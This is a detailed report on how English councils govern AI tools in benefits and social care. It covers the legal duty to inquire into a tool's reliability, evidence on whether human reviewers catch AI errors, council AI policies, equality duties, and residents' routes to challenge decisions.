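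The duty takes its name from a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives, but after an election its new leaders decided to keep the grammar schools. They had little time to choose pupils, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Secretary of State for Education considered the new plan unreasonable and ordered the council to return to the original one.

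In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers, so he did not have enough information to intervene.

In most cases about this duty, the official lacked information about the matter being decided. Huq extends the duty to information about the tool. If a council relies heavily on a program's recommendation to decide Jean's hardship application, it would need to know whether the program gave sound recommendations for applicants like her, as well as her income and rent. How much the council had to find out would depend on its legal powers and on how, and how heavily, it relied on the program.

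The extension seems sensible. An official who relied on an expert report without knowing whether its author had any expertise would struggle to defend the decision, and a program's recommendation can play the same part. The extension would also add to the Supreme Court's judgment in KM, which required councils to check a formula's figure against the cost of the person's services. That check can correct one budget, but examining the formula could reveal that it always allowed 20 minutes for a 30-minute task. Hackney, which used a care formula that its supplier had not let it see, would have had to check the formula's reliability another way, perhaps by comparing a sample of estimates with the real cost of people's care.

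Claimants would still find it hard to win. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the public body to decide what inquiries to make. The court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible or desirable. The missing information must be so important that the decision is irrational without it. Lawyers call this the *Wednesbury* standard.

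Claimants get some help from a later case, *Balajigari* (2019), in which the Court of Appeal held that the more discretion an authority has, the more important it is for it to have the relevant information. A council has a lot of discretion in deciding whether someone's hardship justifies an emergency grant, and almost none in applying the housing benefit formula. The duty may therefore be more useful against a tool that recommends grants than against one that miscalculates housing benefit, although a claimant could challenge a wrong calculation more directly.

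Paul Craig, whose textbook *Administrative Law* Huq discusses, doubts that the ordinary standard is strong enough. He argues that the duty should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests that courts might review decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate because, once an authority relies substantially on a system, information about its reliability may become so central to the decision that deciding without it is irrational.

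The difference would matter most for a council that had made some effort to check the program. A council that had read only the supplier's brochure and then followed almost every recommendation to refuse a grant might lose under either approach. Suppose another council had tested the program on 200 past applications and found that the program agreed with experienced officers in 180 of them. It had not checked whether the 20 disagreements mostly involved disabled people. A court applying the ordinary standard would probably accept that a reasonable authority could stop there. Under Craig's approach, the court might ask why the council had not looked at the 20 cases.

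Huq's approach is easier for a court to adopt, because it keeps the existing standard and changes only what an authority may need to know. It would mainly catch councils that had asked almost nothing. Craig's approach would protect more people, but judges would have to decide how much testing was enough for a particular tool, and a small district council might struggle to pay for that testing. Under either approach, Jean would first have to find out what the council knew about the program when it refused her.

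## What officers can check in practice

A social worker can take a real part in deciding whether Jean Ellis qualifies for care, and so pass the legal test, yet still miss an omission that costs Jean her help at night. How often officers catch such mistakes depends on their working conditions. To find an error and correct it, an officer needs

- the source material behind the output, such as a recording or a bank statement,
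- time to compare the two,
- knowledge of the work and of the mistakes the tool tends to make,
- authority to depart from the output, and
- no penalty for doing so.

### How councils measure up

The social worker who visited Jean can check the assessment against the transcript and her own memory of the visit. The manager who approves the care plan may have only the signed assessment, so the manager's approval adds little protection against an omission. Benefits officers can check a claim against the claimant's documents, but they can't check the risk score, because suppliers keep the weights secret.

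Officers can struggle to find time to check AI output. Some social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's transcription study spent only a few minutes on a draft. LOTI warns that time constraints, financial pressure and performance targets could make oversight impossible. The LGA's *Community led innovation in local government* describes a pilot of Minute, the government's transcription tool, in which some users halved their note-taking time. One council estimated a cut of up to 90% in the time spent recapping some meetings. If a council fills all the time saved with new cases, its staff will have none left for checking.

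In the same pilot, 64% of the 22 councils rated workforce capability as at least a moderate barrier. That figure covers digital skills in general, and knowledge of a particular tool's typical errors is probably rarer. Knowledge of the work matters just as much. A newly qualified social worker may miss what an experienced one would be more likely to notice, such as that an assessment of a woman just home after a fall does not cover nights. People at the meeting Lacey reported on worried about students and new staff using AI before they have learned to record and analyse cases themselves.

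How far decision-makers can depart from a tool's result depends on the tool. The panel in Rafaela Savva's case set her care budget at about twice the formula's figure. Officers using risk-based verification could ask a claimant for more evidence than the score required but not for less.

No published study appears to examine what happens to UK council officers who override a tool. LOTI thinks it may be unfair to hold frontline staff liable for checking AI systems. Fear of blame might make officers more careful, but it might also make agreeing with the tool feel safer, because a mistake the software also made is easier to explain than a mistaken override.

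Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, describes an Austrian court case in which several controls counted against treating an organisation's decisions as solely automated. The controls included training advisers to make independent assessments, routinely scrutinising results, keeping records and discussing the outcome with the person concerned. Many councils could have more of these discussions at little cost. Jean, for example, is well placed to say whether the draft leaves out something she told the social worker.

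### The Information Commissioner's inquiry

The main official evidence on human involvement in councils' benefit systems comes from an ICO inquiry that ended in January 2023. Local Government Lawyer reported that Big Brother Watch had asked for an inquiry in a complaint about hidden welfare algorithms. Bonner (2023) explains in *Addressing concerns on the use of AI by local authorities* that the ICO consulted 11 councils, a range of suppliers and DWP. It chose the councils for their geographical spread and large benefits workloads.

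The ICO found no evidence that the systems had harmed claimants or cost them money. Bonner, then a deputy commissioner, said it was "our understanding" that people were meaningfully involved before any final decision on benefit entitlement. Many suppliers had told the ICO that their products used a simple algorithm, not AI, to reduce administrative work.

The ICO's *Inquiry closure record* explains how staff reached these conclusions. They questioned the suppliers first, used the answers to draft questions for councils, and then reviewed the councils' replies. They left each council to judge whether it needed the software. The published parts of the record don't mention staff inspecting case files, observing officers at work, or counting errors or overrides. The ICO withheld other parts, along with its letter to DWP, so it may have collected more than it released.

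The inquiry is therefore reasonable evidence that councils and suppliers said people were involved, but weak evidence that those people caught mistakes. Councils may also have misjudged how automated their decisions were, as many employers did in the ICO's later work on recruitment. The finding is also hard to reconcile with some councils' use, since 2019, of software that recalculates council tax reduction without an officer seeing the case. The ICO may not have counted council tax reduction as a benefit, or may have thought recalculation too routine to be a final decision.

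DWP's annual report later described the result in stronger terms, referring to "sufficient and meaningful human involvement" (quoted in a freedom of information reply from the ICO, 2023). Bonner had not called the involvement sufficient, and nothing the ICO has published shows that anyone tested whether it was.

### Busy services and one caught error

In August 2026, people working in adult social care were still asking what meaningful review, challenge and accountability look like in busy services, according to Lacey's briefing for the Social Care Institute for Excellence, which promotes good practice in care. The briefing reports wide support for keeping a "human in the loop", but some participants worried that an AI-generated summary could shape a social worker's judgement even though she remained formally accountable for the record.

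The briefing is not a formal study, as it states, and it can't show how many councils lack a good review process. It covers different tools from the ICO's inquiry and doesn't directly contradict the ICO. But it shows that councils can agree on human review in principle without having decided what a reviewer should do.

In interviews from the previous summer, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues asked 17 policymakers, practitioners and specialists about public sector AI, with a focus on special educational needs (*Fault Lines*, 2026). One interviewee described a social worker who had used Copilot to summarise an assessment and, on reading the summary, found that it said "something completely different". The interviewee said that if she had not read it, the person being assessed might not have received the right care plan.

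This account shows that Copilot can get an important assessment badly wrong and that an officer who reads the output can stop the error. It can't show how often either happens. If Copilot produced 100 wrong summaries, a council would have stories like this one whether its officers caught 90 of them or 10. The errors they missed would go unreported unless somebody discovered them later.

The interviewee was also describing a colleague's experience, and the error seems to have been much more obvious than a missing sentence would be.

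Councils could learn more from such cases if they recorded them. But interviewees told Lyu and colleagues that error rates and near misses rarely come up when councils discuss AI. Interviewees also described a lack of formal training, and one complained that the policy on responsible use was full of jargon and "buried somewhere". Several pointed to a "liability mismatch", in which the people formally responsible for oversight do not always have the authority or ability to act. The researchers treat these findings as illustrative because the sample was small and they chose people with relevant experience.

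### What happens when the advice is wrong

Unlike interviews, controlled experiments can measure how often people miss a system's errors, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. Many of these experiments study automation bias. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that people can miss errors even when they have the information to detect them. Giving an officer the transcript therefore isn't enough if, after reading the draft, she thinks she doesn't need to read the transcript.

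*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites aviation research from 1999 in which people cross-checked less when they had an automated aid. It also cites a study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back towards their earlier practice. A council that tests how much its officers rely on an AI tool in the first month of use may therefore get a different result a year later.

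The most relevant recent experiment took place in Los Angeles. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations that help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food assistance, based on common mistakes in real cases. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work without a chatbot and showed the other 94 a suggested answer to every question. They wrote the suggestions in advance, which let them set the chatbot's accuracy at one of ten levels between 53% and 100%.

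| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the weakest group of chatbots helped caseworkers on average. But wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate, especially on easy questions that they usually answered correctly by themselves, where accuracy fell by two thirds. For example, if 75 of 100 caseworkers would have got an easy question right, only about 25 would after seeing a wrong suggestion.

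The caseworkers also rejected good advice. Anyone who copied every suggestion from the best chatbots would have scored at least 96%, but the average score was 76%. On hard questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot got 65% right, compared with 22% for those without help. Caseworkers trusted some answers too much and others too little, so simply telling staff to be more sceptical could make their advice worse.

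Bradford's phone team faces a similar task when it uses Annie to find services for callers. The experiment suggests that Annie could improve the team's advice overall but mislead advisers on some questions they would otherwise have got right. The caseworkers in the experiment were asked not to look anything up, so it tested only how well they review answers without a source to check. An adviser who has time to open the council's own page should do better.

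The Los Angeles result fits a broader pattern. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 100 studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination can still do better than people working alone. In Los Angeles, caseworkers with the chatbot scored 76%, far above the 49% they scored unaided but far below the chatbot's own score.

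Bias is harder for a reviewer to catch. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair and others from a generic system that discriminated, and both groups were equally likely to follow the advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

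Hiring and lending differ from social care, which probably has the same difficulty. Rickman had to compare thousands of summaries to detect the gender bias in those Gemma wrote. A social worker with only one summary has nothing to compare it with. More time and better training might help her notice that a particular condition is missing, but they wouldn't reveal a gender bias across many summaries.

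### Ben Green's critique

Ben Green (2021) used evidence of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* to argue that governments should stop relying on human oversight as their main safeguard. He examined 41 policies from around the world, 20 of which restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as UK data protection law does.

Green found that policies relied on people to check algorithms, although most research suggested that people could not do this reliably. The policies therefore gave a "false sense of security", which made it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools and to blame the officer at the end of the process when something went wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

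The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, similarly warns that common assumptions about oversight are too optimistic, including the assumption that a system will refer unusual cases to a person. A draft that omits Jean's needs at night may look routine, so the software may not refer it to anyone.

Other researchers are more hopeful about human oversight. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that it can work, citing child welfare staff who corrected mistaken algorithmic advice. The article accepts that oversight often fails, and reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It proposes requiring organisations to test their reviewers. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites a randomised trial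 of student advising at Georgia State University, where about two thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm lacked.

Green also wants evidence that review works and does not propose to abandon it, so the two positions differ mainly on how much to expect from a well-designed check. For councils, the answer probably depends on the tool. A social worker can compare a draft with the transcript and find that a sentence is missing. When a tool gives a household a 12% risk of homelessness, a housing officer can only judge whether the prediction seems sensible, because she can't yet know whether the household will keep its home. Green's critique therefore applies more strongly to predictive scores than to drafts, for which councils could realistically build and test a good review process.

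### How many errors remain

Suppose a council completes 1,000 AI-drafted care assessments a year. Call an error serious if it could change the support someone receives, and assume that no draft contains more than one. Then

serious errors that remain = drafts × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If a council produces 1,000 drafts a year, 10% contain a serious error and social workers catch 80% of those errors, then 20 people a year would end up with a wrong record (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20). These figures are invented because no council appears to have published either rate.

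| Drafts with a serious error | Social workers catch 50% | Catch 80% | Catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (20 drafts) | 10 remain | 4 remain | 1 remains |
| 10% (100 drafts) | 50 remain | 20 remain | 5 remain |
| 20% (200 drafts) | 100 remain | 40 remain | 10 remain |

A more accurate tool may also make its users less careful. A social worker who completes five assessments a month would see a serious error about once every two months at a 10% error rate, but only once every ten months at 2%. If social workers then caught 40% of errors instead of 80%, 12 errors would remain across the council instead of the 4 in the table. That is fewer than the 20 that remain at a 10% error rate, but it is only a 40% reduction from a tool that makes 80% fewer errors.

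The council also needs to know how accurate its records were before. Suppose that social workers who write their own assessments make serious errors in 4% of them, or 40 a year. A tool with a 10% error rate then improves the records only if they catch more than 60% of its mistakes:

break-even catch rate = 1 − (error rate without the tool ÷ error rate of the drafts)

A thorough check would use up part of the time saved, which in Swindon was 150 minutes for writing up an assessment. A 35-minute conversation produces about 5,250 words, which take 22 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Allowing another 15 minutes to compare the transcript with the draft and correct the draft, the check would take 37 minutes, or about a quarter of the saving. For a 90-minute conversation, the check would take about 71 minutes, or nearly half. Swindon's staff presumably did some checking already, so the extra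 time might be less. But for social workers who save only two or three minutes, a full check would take longer than the time saved.

The value of the full check depends on how many more errors it finds than a quick one. Suppose a five-minute skim catches 40% of serious errors and the 37-minute check catches 80%. For 1,000 drafts a year, 100 of them faulty, the longer check would catch 40 more errors and take an extra 533 hours, or about 13 hours for each additional error caught. That seems a reasonable use of time if a missed error would leave somebody without care for a year.

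A council that doesn't have the staff time to check every case fully could reserve the full check for people who look ineligible from the draft. If there were 200 of them, the extra work would fall to about 107 hours. However, this would miss errors that leave someone eligible but with too little care.

### Measuring the check

The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of outputs that officers reject or change in substance, not counting corrections to spelling and tone. Many councils could get a better figure by comparing each draft with the signed version than by using the survey Wilson and colleagues propose, which would ask staff how often they override AI.

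A low correction rate may just mean that the tool makes few errors, so the council could also have a second person compare a random sample of original drafts with the recordings. Suppose this person finds serious errors in 20 of 200 drafts, and the social workers had corrected 12 of those 20. The social workers caught 60% of the drafts with serious errors, and an estimated 10% of the tool's drafts contain such errors.

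Adding known errors to drafts measures the catch rate more directly. A manager takes copies of old cases, puts a mistake into some of the drafts and asks social workers to review them all in the usual way. The mistakes should include omissions and unsupported inferences as well as obvious inventions. If staff catch 28 of 40, the catch rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The unaltered drafts show how often staff change something that was right, as the Los Angeles caseworkers did.

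Officers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than they do in their normal work. Planting errors in live work would be more realistic, but a missed error could end up in somebody's care record, so the software would have to remove it before sign-off. In either case, the council should use the results to improve the process and not to punish individuals, because staff who fear punishment may start to make needless changes to protect themselves.

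Councils can easily measure how long each review takes if the software records when an officer opens a draft and when she signs it. If she signs a six-page assessment after 40 seconds, she has not checked it. A long review is much weaker evidence that she has, because she may have left the draft open while she answered the phone. Councils should therefore look at the shortest reviews as well as the average, and compare review times with the results of the seeded tests. If reviews of under ten minutes miss most of the omissions, managers will know how much time to leave for each review in the working day.

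## How councils approve, test and disclose their tools

Testing a tool properly before launch leaves council officers with fewer mistakes to catch later. Wigan Council released its AI policy in reply to a freedom of information request, and the policy describes how a tool goes from first proposal to regular review.

### One tool under Wigan's policy

Wigan's social workers use a mobile app called Conversation to Assessment to record visits and transcribe them into an assessment template. The app can record without an internet connection. The council has not described how it approved the app, so suppose a manager proposed it today.

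The manager would start with a digital transformation lead, who checks whether the council's log of AI use cases already lists the same tool for the same problem. If not, the lead adds an entry and the AI Working Group reviews it. The group meets monthly and includes people from digital services, information governance, audit, performance, human resources and communications. Other staff join occasionally, but social workers, who are most likely to notice that a draft has left out something important, have no permanent seat.

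The group then grades the use case.

- Red uses are banned. They include decision-making with no human oversight at any stage, and secretly monitoring residents to collect data for AI tools.
- Amber uses are high-risk. They are intended to influence a decision about a person, or they could seriously harm someone's health or safety, affect their human rights or cost the council money.
- Green uses could not conceivably harm anyone and are not intended to influence a decision about an individual.

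Using an app to draft Jean Ellis's care assessment looks amber under Wigan's policy, because the council will use the assessment to decide what support she gets. But the policy gives a green rating to a "preparatory step" towards an assessment that a person completes, and a manager might describe the app that way. The policy also rates as amber any use that needs a full data protection impact assessment (DPIA), in which an organisation identifies the risks of using personal data. Recording conversations about people's health with new technology very probably needs one, which would make the app amber even if a manager called it preparatory.

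Chat assistants are harder to grade. One that wrongly tells a resident she can't claim housing benefit could cost her thousands of pounds, so it can't be graded green, but the amber list mentions financial harm to the council and not to residents. Wigan has not disclosed the grade it gave any of its tools.

An amber tool has to go through nine steps.

| Step | Would it reveal inaccurate drafts? |
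|---|---|
| Name an accountable senior officer | No, but staff know whom to tell |
| Plan the testing, validation and monitoring | Yes, if someone compares enough drafts with the recordings |
| Read the supplier's terms and instructions | No |
| Get technical approval | Rarely |
| Screen for data protection risks | Possibly, if a full DPIA follows and examines accuracy |
| Complete a transparency record, if decisions are automated | No |
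| Set up feedback and error reporting | Only the errors that somebody notices |
| Tell people that the council is using AI | No, but Jean may read her assessment more carefully |
| Review the use at least every six months | Yes, if the review includes new tests |

The test plan is therefore the main protection against an inaccurate tool. Wigan's policy calls for thorough testing but does not set a number of cases or an acceptable error rate. A small test can easily miss serious errors. If 2% of drafts contain a serious error and staff test 20 drafts, there is a 67% chance that they will find none (0.98²⁰). With 150 drafts, the chance is about 5%.

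For technical approval, Wigan's Joint Architecture Group looks at a tool's security, its data storage and whether it logs its use. High-risk tools should also be able to alert staff to errors. Software can easily detect a failed recording, but it is much worse at detecting a plausible sentence that the speaker never said.

The six-monthly reviews are a strength of the policy because a supplier can change the underlying language model without changing the product's name. The policy is weaker in letting similar uses rely on an existing review. Wigan is developing a version of the assessment app for children's services, where a visit may involve two parents and several children talking over each other. Good results from conversations with one older person would be weak evidence of how well the app handles such visits.

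Wigan tested AI that compared applications with set criteria and recommended a result, but it had not taken any of these uses beyond testing when it answered the request. The policy it released was valid until 19 February 2026, so the rules may have changed since.

### Lewisham's unpublished policy

Lewisham also has an AI policy, but refused to show it to Salamander News, a local news site. Stein (2026), in *Hi, how can I help?*, reported on 3 December that all Lewisham staff have access to Microsoft Copilot. The council confirmed that it has no AI steering group, has no committee overseeing AI and does not report its AI activity to councillors. A group within the IT department approves new projects and may or may not involve other services. The departments that run AI also check whether staff follow the policy.

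Lewisham told Stein that its policy covers privacy, security, bias, accountability, transparency and human oversight. It said that information governance, IT and other departments manage AI together, and that its oversight arrangements are still developing.

Residents can't find out whether Lewisham requires an accuracy test, and councillors are unlikely to ask about the testing of a tool they have never heard of. A scrutiny committee discussed AI in July 2026, but it discussed residents' use of AI, which officers said had led to more and longer enquiries. About 500 officers help to answer complaints and enquiries, and the council has not explained how much they use AI to do so. Lewisham's policy may still be as thorough as Wigan's, and the article does not identify a welfare tool that has gone wrong.

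Neighbouring Southwark has published its policy and has a steering group for AI and data that meets monthly. It has reported on its AI work at the last four meetings of the IT service it shares with Lewisham and Brent.

Wigan is more open than Lewisham, since it released its policy on request. The two councils differ less on scrutiny by councillors, because Wigan's policy leaves approval to its working group, its technical group and a Digital Board, and gives no committee of councillors a role.

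### The equality duty and the Bridges case

A tool can be accurate on average and still work worse for some groups. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires councils in England, Scotland and Wales to consider this. They must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty covers characteristics including age, disability, race and sex. It governs how a council reaches a decision and doesn't guarantee an equal outcome. Northern Ireland has a separate law.

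The leading case on software is *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged the force's use of cameras in the city to scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with a watchlist. There was evidence that facial recognition could make more mistakes with women and people from ethnic minorities, but the force had never investigated whether its own software did.

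The police relied partly on human review, with an officer checking each match before anyone approached the person. The court held that this was not enough to meet the equality duty, and observed that people also make mistakes in identifying faces. The software's supplier had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons. The judges understood why, but held that a public body can't pass its duty to a company. The force's own figures covered only people who had triggered an alert. The system had deleted everyone else's data, so nobody could work out whether it wrongly flagged one group more often than another.

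The court ruled that the force had acted unlawfully because it had not done what it reasonably could, either itself or through independent testing, to find out whether the software was biased. The court did not find that the software was biased.

By the same reasoning, a council can't meet the duty just by having a social worker sign every AI-drafted assessment. It could instead repeat Rickman's gender-swapping experiment on its own tool, using 100 old case notes. For a risk score with secret weights, it could compare how often the score flags correct claims from disabled and non-disabled people. Staff would need to review some unflagged claims to make that comparison. Otherwise, their figures would have the same gap as the police figures.

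*Bridges* does not settle how much testing is enough. The judges did not set a sample size or a maximum difference between groups, and the case involved a new and controversial technology that scanned thousands of faces. A court would probably expect less testing from a council that used a spreadsheet to add up care hours. A council that tested its tool, found a small difference and seriously considered how to respond might also have met the duty.

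Wigan's policy warns about bias and recommends testing how a tool responds to different inputs. However, the nine amber steps don't include an equality impact assessment, the document in which councils usually record that they have considered the equality duty. A bias self-assessment appears only in an optional example framework. Wigan may well carry out equality assessments under another procedure, but a manager who followed only the AI policy could complete the steps without one.

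### The November 2026 guidance

On 20 November 2026, the Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care jointly published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, the government's first guidance on AI that covers both children's and adults' social care in England. The guidance is mainly for councils and consists of a main document and a quick guide for practitioners. The two departments describe it as a foundation and expect to add further resources.

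The new guidance is non-statutory, so councils are not obliged to follow it, whereas they must follow the statutory guidance under the Care Act unless they have a good reason not to. A court could still treat the new guidance as relevant if a council ignored it without explanation.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) announces guidance that sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, with practical advice. It lists transcription, translation and "identifying gaps in support" among the useful tasks. A tool that identifies gaps in support is recommending what a person needs, so it should be tested more carefully than one that only writes up a conversation.

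The chief social worker for children, Isabelle Trowler, said in the announcement that organisations must take responsibility for governing AI and supporting its use. Blackmore (2026), in slides for the profession's regulator, Social Work England, says social workers are responsible for accurate records and for the use of AI. These positions are compatible, because a social worker can reasonably answer for a wrong statement about a visit she made, but only the council can find out how often its tool produces such statements.

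The Department of Health and Social Care's separate advice for organisations such as care homes, *Using AI in adult social care* (September 2026), states explicitly that a member of care staff must check any AI-written care plan for accuracy. A carer who helps someone every day is well placed to make that check. The advice also warns that there is limited evidence that generative AI can produce truly personalised plans.

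Consent was still causing difficulty shortly before the guidance came out. It was the subject of the first practice surgery in the project Lacey described, which the Department of Health and Social Care funded partly to inform future guidance. The November guidance isn't binding, so each council still decides how to ask for consent, which meetings to record, how many errors to tolerate and whether to publish its results.

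In its March 2026 call for evidence, *AI and other digital technology in children's social care*, the UK Government acknowledged that it had "limited information" on how staff were using these tools in practice. The November announcement cites Swindon's time savings in support of its case but gives no figure for accuracy.

Councils that build predictive models for children's services have had more detailed advice for longer. The Department for Education's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024), also non-statutory, sets out ten stages, from defining the problem to retiring the tool, with separate stages for ethics and testing. Bristol might have a record of why it dropped its models if it had followed a proper retirement stage.

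Scotland issued guidance three months before England did. In August, McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace (2026) sent *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* to the chief executives of health boards and councils on behalf of the Scottish Government, the councils' association COSLA and the Digital Office for Scottish Local Government.

### What 60 councils told the ministry

The housing and local government ministry, MHCLG, held four drop-in sessions on AI ethics for English councils in April 2026. MHCLG Digital's *From engagement to delivery* (2026) summarises feedback from 60 councils. They said there were no clear minimum expectations for all councils, and that existing guidance was plentiful but fragmented and too general to help with everyday decisions. Many discussions of ethics covered only data protection and other legal duties, and councils lacked the skills and training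 to buy, use and govern AI tools.

Those 60 councils are 19% of England's 317. They chose to attend a session on AI ethics, so they are probably more engaged with the subject than most, and the others are unlikely to be much clearer about what they should do. The ministry does not say how many of the 60 raised each point.

A manager can easily have too much guidance but no minimum standard. She might read several documents that recommend "appropriate testing" and still not know whether to test 20 drafts or 150. The government intends the November guidance to give social care a single reference point, which should help. But it doesn't cover housing benefit, hardship grants or homelessness, where councils also use risk scores and automated processing.

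The ministry is paying the Local Government Association to help produce a local government playbook and standard assessment templates. The templates would combine data protection, equality and other checks in one document, so a council with a policy like Wigan's would be less likely to overlook the equality duty. The ministry also planned workshops for August and September on whether it could set a baseline for all councils, with the aim of designing a model AI policy.

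These templates could also improve accuracy if they require councils to record how many outputs they tested, how many serious errors they found and who judged them. If councils only have to record whether they tested, one that tried 20 drafts will give the same answer as one that tried 500.

### Training

According to Blackmore, 86% of social workers who graduated in the past five years had no specific preparation for using AI during their education. This is not very surprising, since many finished their courses before councils started using transcription tools, but it means employers have to provide most of the training.

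It is unclear how well councils approve, test and disclose their AI tools. ITPro's *Nearly half of UK councils are letting staff use AI tools*, apparently from 2024, reports freedom of information requests by WalkMe, a company that helps organisations adopt software. Only a quarter of councils had a policy on using AI at work, and 39% let staff use it without one. Three councils had a dedicated budget for generative AI tools or training. WalkMe had a commercial interest in finding a problem, and councils have done a lot since then, so these figures are more useful as a record of that time than as a guide to current practice.

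Most of the more recent evidence is about individual training programmes. Wigan has given some staff general training through the company Multiverse and started an AI apprenticeship with 30 people. Southwark is running an AI literacy programme. The ministry is considering training for councillors, which might help them ask better questions about tools in their area.

The Department for Education funded national discussions on AI in children's social care between June and October 2026, involving hundreds of social workers, managers and data staff. Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026) reports strong agreement that professional judgement must stay central, and a view that councils need to rethink how they check the quality of AI-assisted work. The organisers developed a training framework with learning objectives for five sessions.

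The content of the sessions will matter more than attendance. A course on writing good prompts and protecting personal data won't necessarily help a social worker notice that Jean's draft leaves out the night. Practising on drafts with planted errors would probably help more. Managers could then compare trained and untrained staff, which none of these programmes appears to have done.

### What a transparency record contains

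Outsiders can learn about a council's tool most easily if the council publishes a record under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the government's template for describing such tools. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, and tools that interact with the public directly, such as chat assistants. Central government departments must use it, as must arm's-length bodies that provide public services or deal directly with the public. Councils can use it, as Leeds did, but the government does not require them to.

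Eichler (2026) reported in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* that the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of these tools recommended that the government require transparency reporting.

Wigan requires staff to complete a record under the national standard for any high-risk use that involves automated decision-making. The council then chooses whether to publish the record in full, publish part of it or keep it private. This rule covers fewer tools than the national standard does. Wigan's adult social care assistant would need a record if a government department ran it, because it interacts directly with residents, but it may not need one under Wigan's policy because it only gives information. The assessment app might also be exempt, because it drafts a document and an officer makes the decision.

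Because councils publish these records voluntarily, the number of records is a poor measure of how much AI they use. A council with ten tools might publish a record only for the one it is proudest of, and a council with no records might have no tools or might not have written records for them.

A full record includes who is responsible for the tool, what it is for, how it works, what data it uses and how people review its output. It also covers the main risks, any impact assessments and how someone can appeal. This is far more than most residents could learn from a privacy notice. A journalist or a welfare charity could use the record to ask specific questions, such as why a model uses postcode data.

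However, the council writes the record itself, and nobody independent has to test the tool before publication. A council can describe the tool's accuracy in terms that are hard to interpret. The record also describes the tool at one point in time, often around its launch, and may not include the errors that staff find later or how often they override it.

A record also does not cover individual cases. If Jean's council published one for its transcription tool, she could learn that social workers use the tool to draft assessments and are supposed to check the drafts. She would still have to ask the council whether the tool had drafted her assessment, and what her social worker changed.

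## How a resident can challenge the result

Jean Ellis can challenge most welfare decisions without knowing whether the council used AI. If her housing benefit letter gives the wrong pension figure, she can send in her pension statement and ask for a correction. But she needs to know about the tool when she can't see the problem in the letter. To object to a risk score, for example, she would have to find out that the council used one, which band it put her in, and whether that was why she had to supply three months of bank statements. Warwick Law in the Community cite a review by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, which found that people were often unaware of such systems and confused about how to appeal.

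### What letters and records reveal

A decision letter should give the result and explain how to challenge it. For housing benefit, Jean can check the income and rent the council used, and she has a month to ask for a written statement of reasons. After a care assessment, the council must tell her in writing why it found her eligible or ineligible. Neither letter has to mention software unless the decision was solely automated and the Article 22C safeguards apply.

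Jean can ask to see what a tool produced in her case by making a subject access request, which is free and covers the personal data an organisation holds about her. The council normally has a month to reply, or up to three months if the request is complex. If she asks only for "my file", she may get just the signed assessment, so she should ask for the recording, the transcript, the AI draft, the signed version and any risk score. Comparing the draft with the signed version would show what the social worker changed, and the transcript would show what both versions left out. But the council may already have deleted the recording, and it can withhold social work records if releasing them is likely to cause serious harm. It probably won't disclose the secret weights used to calculate a score.

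A resident who asks the council for their records may not receive them before the deadline for a challenge. Residents have 21 days to request a review of a homelessness decision and a month to appeal a housing benefit decision, while the council has at least a month to provide the records. It is therefore safer to lodge the challenge first and send the evidence when it arrives.

A resident can use a freedom of information request to ask how the council works in general, such as which tools it has bought and how many errors it found in testing. The council normally has 20 working days to respond. The Warwick students learned through such requests that Stoke-on-Trent had used telephone chatbots in its benefits department since September 2024.

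Public bodies sometimes refuse to disclose whether they use AI. A tax adviser, Thomas Elsbury, asked HMRC whether a team checking claims for research tax relief used large language models. HMRC confirmed that it held relevant information but withheld it, then argued that it should have neither confirmed nor denied holding it. Society for Computers & Law's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) reports that the tribunal rejected this change of position and found no evidence that a simple confirmation would help fraudsters. The ruling doesn't bind other tribunals, but a council that refuses to confirm or deny using an AI tool for benefits would be wise to have better evidence than HMRC did.

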